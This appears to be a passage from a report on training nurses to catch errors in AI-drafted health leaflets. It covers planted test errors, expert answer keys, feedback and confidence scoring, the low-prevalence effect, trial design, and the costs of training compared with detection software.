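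The course designers should also rewrite the true version without introducing errors, so that traces of editing don't appear only in the false one. They should then show both versions to people who don't know the subject and can't look anything up, and ask which is false. If these people are right much more than half the time, something other than the facts reveals the answer.

The course should also include clumsy texts that are true, so that trainees don't start assuming that badly written texts are false. But if all the clumsy texts were true, trainees could learn to trust bad writing instead, much as the people in Unkelbach's experiment learned to distrust statements that were easy to process. So the share of false texts should be the same among the clumsy texts as among the polished ones, which makes the likelihood ratio for polish 1.

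### Planted errors and natural ones

Course designers know where a planted error is and can choose its kind and difficulty. Natural errors, which a model makes without being asked to, are a better sample of what nurses will meet, but finding them would be slow. Lin and colleagues reported 20 cases among 1,161 authentic peer reviews, or about 1.7%.

The main risk with planted errors is that they don't resemble real ones. Many airports face the same problem with software that projects stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags, to keep security staff alert and measure how many threats they catch. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images. About 24% had visible faults, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. In 26%, the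 scene was implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. At least one of these problems appeared in 34% of the images.

A false sentence planted in a leaflet can be unrealistic in the same two ways. It can clash with the text around it, or it can be an error that no current model would make. A trainee who learns to spot either kind may still miss the errors that models actually make.

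There is some evidence that practice on planted errors can help with finding natural ones. Lin and colleagues trained a detector only on planted errors, and it found all the natural errors that experts had marked in authentic reviews. But that detector was a program, and there were few natural errors. A sensible compromise is to use planted errors for most of the practice and natural ones for at least a third of the test, and to score the two separately. If trainees do much better on the planted errors, the designers need to make those errors more realistic.

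### Getting experts to agree on the answers

*FindTheFlaws* (2025) is a good model for the answer key. It contains five sets of questions, in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban, with long solutions that experts have confirmed as correct or marked to show the errors. All the errors in one of the medical sets are natural, while other sets include planted ones. Two or three specialists reviewed an item, and the clinicians took a median of 29 minutes per question.

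Researchers often report agreement between reviewers as a number called kappa, which allows for the fact that people agree on some items by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two pharmacists agree on 90% of the texts. If each marks half of them as wrong, they would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If each marks only 10% as wrong, they would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. Kappa is lower in the second case because two pharmacists who accept nearly everything would agree on most texts by chance.

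For the nurses' course, two pharmacists should judge each text separately and record the passage that supports their verdict. A third should settle disagreements by reading both passages rather than by voting. If the three still can't agree because the evidence is missing, the text can join the "not established" items. If they can't agree for some other reason, the designers should drop the text, because it would be unfair to fail a nurse on a question that three pharmacists couldn't answer. Dropping these texts makes the test somewhat easier than real work.

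People who agree that a text is wrong may still disagree about where the error is. *FindTheFlaws* reports this difficulty for science and mathematics questions, even though both the correct and the flawed answers were known. In the false proof about multiples of 12, one checker might mark the words "By the same reasoning" and another the conclusion that 4 divides n, and both would have found the error. The answer key should therefore list every acceptable location. Trainees should get separate scores for flagging a wrong text and for explaining what is wrong with it, because a nurse who flags a faulty leaflet for the wrong reason will correct the wrong sentence.

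### Practice with feedback and confidence ratings

Trainees should find out whether they were right immediately after judging each text, and see the passage that proves it. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of texts, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o, and had to pick the human one. Those who learned the answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who learned their results only at the end. Only the group with immediate feedback improved during the trial.

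That trial was about authorship, so it supports the method but doesn't show that it works for errors. Feedback isn't always enough either. One of the two groups in Dugan and colleagues' game was told the answer after every round and never improved. Explaining each error probably helps, which is another reason to have the pharmacists record their evidence.

Feedback also improved people's sense of when they were right. Without it, Milička and colleagues' participants did worse than chance on the pairs they felt most certain about. With it, their most confident answers were usually correct. A nurse needs this ability in order to decide when to stop checking, so the course should ask for a probability that each text is wrong, and score it. A standard method is the Brier score:

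penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the text is wrong and 0 if it is right. A nurse who gives a wrong text a 90% chance of being wrong gets a penalty of 0.01, but the same rating for a right text gets a penalty of 0.81. Someone who always answers 50% averages 0.25, so when half of the texts are wrong, a useful score has to be lower than 0.25. Trainees should also see their results grouped by rating. Of the texts they rated about 80% likely to be wrong, about 80% should have been wrong.

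A good Brier score does not prove skill when errors are rare. If 2% of texts are wrong, a nurse who reads none of them and gives each a 2% chance of being wrong gets a Brier score of about 0.02, which looks excellent even though the nurse has found no errors.

The first sessions can be untimed, but later ones should allow only as much time as the nurses have at work, which the designers can measure by timing some of them. If well-trained nurses pass without a time limit and fail with one, that is a reason to change their workload, since more lessons won't give them time to open a source.

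### When most texts are correct

About half of the texts in early practice should be wrong, because trainees need to see many errors to learn from them. Errors are less common in real drafts, so more of the texts a trainee flags at work will be false alarms. If a nurse flags 80% of wrong texts and 40% of right ones, and 2% of the texts at work are wrong, only about 4% of the texts the nurse flags there will be wrong.

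| Result for 1,000 texts | Practice, 50% wrong | Work, 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 400 | 16 |
| Errors missed | 100 | 4 |
| False alarms | 200 | 392 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 4% |

If each flag takes ten minutes to settle, the nurse will spend 68 hours at work to find 16 errors. Most colleagues would stop listening to the nurse long before then. The same nurse could have seemed quite competent during training, where two out of three flags were right.

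The hit rate of 80% probably wouldn't last either. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues established it in 2005 with experiments on visual search, and others have since found it in radiologists and airport screeners. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a review of 29 publications, draws on some studies in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30% or 40% just because targets became rarer.

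Caruso and colleagues found that people are much more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, by about 1.8 standard deviations on average. That estimate may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Nobody seems to have measured how rarity affects people checking a model's prose, but it would be surprising if it didn't make them more reluctant to report errors too.

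Feedback after every item made the shift larger, presumably because people kept learning that they had been right to report nothing. A nurse who is told 98 times out of 100 that a leaflet was fine will learn to approve leaflets. The course should therefore give feedback after every item while errors are common, then switch to giving results only at the end of each session when errors become rare. End-of-session results did not enlarge the shift in Caruso and colleagues' analysis, though all the evidence on them came from one publication.

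A field experiment supports giving people feedback on test items in which errors are common. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) asked 290 users of a medical image-labelling app to identify cancerous blood cells, which appeared in 20% of the images they had to label. The users also labelled test images, mixed in with the rest, and received feedback on them. When 20% of the test images showed cancerous cells, users missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the real work. When 50% did, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Making errors common in the test items therefore shifts response bias, and it suits work in which a miss does much more harm than a needless check.

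Adding more reviewers does not reliably help, because rarity affects them all in the same direction. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, individuals missed 51% of cancerous cells when only 10% of the images were cancerous, and groups of seven deciding by majority vote missed even more. In the field experiment, with the rarer feedback, groups of nine voting yes or no missed 28% of the cancerous cells, but when the researchers averaged nine people's probabilities and corrected them, the group missed only about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%.

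The correction uses the test images to estimate how far people's ratings are off:

corrected log-odds = α × original log-odds + β

If a group's ratings are consistently too low, β will be positive. With α at 1 and β at 1, a rating of 40% becomes 64%. But the method needs pooled ratings. When Epping and colleagues corrected each person's ratings without pooling them, individuals missed about 60%. A health service could use the pooled version for its riskiest leaflets, where it can assign several readers.

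Rare errors may also be hard to catch because the work is boring. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on an experiment with 60 people. If the same is true of reading, checking text for an hour at a time is better than checking it for a whole day.

### Planted errors in daily work

The airports' system suggests how to maintain the skill after a course. When a screener spots a projected weapon, the software reveals that it was a test. Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass an image test before returning to work, according to Riz à Porta and colleagues.

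Becker and colleagues' experiments suggest that such tests may also improve detection directly. In one, students searched 250 screens, 10% of which contained a target. Adding 50 test screens with feedback raised their hit rate on the original 250 without raising false alarms. In another, which tracked students' eyes, the hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. But false alarms were so rare throughout that a modest change in response bias would have been hard to see. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that Wolfe and colleagues had tried seven remedies, and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but those did raise false alarms.

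A health service could insert a false statement into one draft in 20, rotating through all eight kinds. The software must restore the original text as soon as the nurse gives a verdict, because an error left in a leaflet could hurt someone. The service should also count how often nurses reject sound drafts. The airports' minimum is a hit rate, which a screener can raise just by stopping more bags.

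### Testing whether the course works

A trial should assign nurses to the course at random and test those who take it and those who don't at the same time. Without an untrained group, nobody can tell what the course achieved, as the trial of physicians with 20 hours of AI training showed. The untrained nurses should spend the same number of hours on a general course about AI, so that extra attention can't explain a difference between the groups. They can take the detection course afterwards.

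The trial must report d′ and the false-alarm rate alongside the hit rate, because a hit rate can look good on its own even when people discriminate poorly. *Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography* describes a six-month course after which radiographers caught a median of 73.3% of the abnormal mammograms in a test. They also flagged 49.5% of the normal ones, which puts d′ at about 0.63. The test was deliberately hard, and US radiologists had flagged 38.9% of the same normal films in ordinary practice, so the radiographers were not as bad as the d′ suggests.

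The hit rate can rise after training while people get worse at telling the two kinds of case apart. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, radiologists caught more cancers after practice with feedback, but they also recalled more healthy women, and one overall measure of how well they distinguished the two groups fell by 5.4%. The second set of images differed from the first and may have been harder. Having half the radiologists start with one set and half with the other would have controlled for any difference in difficulty.

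The test texts should cover topics that the lessons did not, and should come from models released after the practice material was written. In Penn Engineering's *Can Humans Learn To Spot Fake Text?*, Dugan expects chatbots' errors to keep evolving. If the test used the same models as the lessons, students could pass by memorising those models' mistakes instead of learning to check a text.

The length of the test depends on how precise it needs to be. To estimate a hit rate of about 70% to within 10 points, with 95% confidence, the number of wrong texts needed is:

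1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 81

The test has 162 texts, 81 wrong and 81 right. If only 2% were wrong, as at work, a nurse would have to read about 4,050 texts to meet 81 errors. The main test therefore has to contain a much higher share of errors than is realistic, and the nurses' performance under realistic conditions has to be measured with the errors planted in their daily work. The 81 errors include only about ten of each kind, which is enough to compare kinds across a class but not to show that a particular nurse is weak at spotting omissions.

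Measuring the course's effect takes more people but fewer texts per person. A common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group is 16 × (standard deviation of scores ÷ difference to be detected)². If d′ varies between nurses with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is a guess, detecting an improvement of 0.3 takes about 44 trained nurses and 44 untrained ones.

Both groups should take another test, with new texts, about three months later. Fan and Chang tested their students immediately, so the gain might have faded later, as the effect of the *Bad News* game did for players who had no tests in between. Retests may act as practice, so the trial shouldn't include extra ones unless the nurses will also take them in real life.

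### A sample course

The plan below allows three minutes per text for practice with feedback, just under two and a half for the rare-error sessions, and two for the tests. The last column gives the main basis for each part.

| Part | Hours | Texts | Wrong texts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson on the checks, with a matched pair for each kind of error | 3 | 16 | 8 | Inference |
| Practice with feedback after each text | 8 | 160 | 80 | Trials on recognising machine-written text |
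| Practice with rare errors, results at the end | 4 | 100 | 5 | Experiments on visual search |
| Final test, in several sittings | 5.4 | 162 | 81 | Sampling arithmetic |
| Retest after three months | 2.7 | 80 | 40 | Fading effects of other training |

To pass, a nurse would have to find and explain at least 57 of the 81 errors and reject no more than eight of the 81 sound texts. That is a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, or a d′ of about 1.8. If 2% of the texts in a job were wrong, a nurse who kept up those rates would catch 14 of the 20 wrong texts in every 1,000 and raise 98 false alarms instead of 392.

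The pass mark is a judgement about what the work requires, and it may be too ambitious. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Chance also affects who passes. A nurse whose true hit rate is 60% would catch at least the required 57 errors about 4% of the time, and one whose true rate is exactly 70% would do so only about half the time. Anyone who just misses should get a second attempt with new texts.

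Most of the cost of the material is experts' time. The plan needs 510 items, most of them in matched pairs. If two pharmacists each spend 29 minutes on an item, as the clinicians for *FindTheFlaws* did, checking takes 493 hours. If writing takes half an hour per item and a third pharmacist checks one item in five, the total is about 800 hours, or $80,000 at $100 an hour.

The material costs $800 per nurse if 100 nurses share it. Each nurse's 23 hours cost about $1,150 at $50 an hour, and teaching and marking might add $100, for a total of about $2,050 per nurse. These rates are guesses. For comparison, Learning Academy's *Aviation Security* lists a one-day course in recognising threats on X-rays at $475 before tax, not counting the screener's wages. If ten health services shared the material among 1,000 nurses, the total would fall to about $1,330 per nurse. The services would have to replace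 some of the material every year as medical advice and models change.

### Whether the money would be better spent on tools or fewer texts

Training 100 nurses would cost about $205,000. Suppose each nurse checks 1,000 drafts a year, of which 2% are wrong, and the course raises their hit rate by the ten percentage points that Fan and Chang found. They would catch 200 more errors in the first year, at a cost of about $1,000 per extra error caught. If 20% of the drafts were wrong, the cost would be about $100 per extra error caught.

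Software looks much cheaper. Perplexity Decider, one of the models that Liu and colleagues tested, caught 69% of the texts that contradicted or went beyond their source and wrongly flagged 3% of the rest. At those rates it would find 1,380 of the 2,000 errors in the nurses' 100,000 drafts and raise 2,940 false alarms. Running it would cost a few dollars at most. Checking all 4,320 flags at ten minutes each would take 720 hours, or $36,000 of nurses' time. Even if the nurses would have caught half of the 1,380 errors anyway, catching the other half would cost about $52 per error.

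Several tools together can catch more errors than the best single tool. In November 2026, Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, 2026). The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together the systems caught 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which add up when systems are combined, so we don't know how much time people would need to separate the 93 real errors from the false alarms.

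On these figures, a health service should buy the software first. The case for training then depends on the errors the software misses. All seven that escaped every system in Litvak's test were omissions. The physicians in the study of patient messages caught few errors of any kind, and caught omissions about as often as others, so the errors people miss seem less concentrated in omissions than the software's. A tool that compares a leaflet with its source also can't help if the source is out of date. A course for nurses who have such a tool should therefore spend less time on invented citations and more on missing information, outdated sources and deciding which of the tool's flags to believe.

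The other alternative is to ask for fewer texts, which costs the least. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the number of undetected errors as V × p × (1 − d), where V is the number of texts, p is the chance that a text is wrong and d is the chance that a reviewer catches the error. When texts arrive faster than reviewers can read them properly, d falls. Suppose a service doubles its output from 1,000 leaflets to 2,000 without hiring anyone, and d falls from 80% to 60%. If 2% of leaflets are wrong, undetected errors rise from 4 to 16, an increase that no course is likely to offset.

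But cutting the number of leaflets doesn't make anyone better at checking those that remain, and many readers can't control how much text they receive. Nurses also have to answer patients who arrive with a chatbot's advice on their phones.

The argument for training would be stronger if a course reduced false alarms. Cutting a nurse's false-alarm rate from 40% to 10% would save about 49 hours per 1,000 drafts, worth $2,450, more than the course costs, but no trial has shown such an improvement.

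The health service could test this with its first 100 nurses by randomly giving half of them the course and, separately, half of them the software, so that 25 have both and 25 have neither. Each comparison would then be between two groups of 50 nurses. The service could count the errors left in the finished leaflets before deciding what to buy for everyone else.
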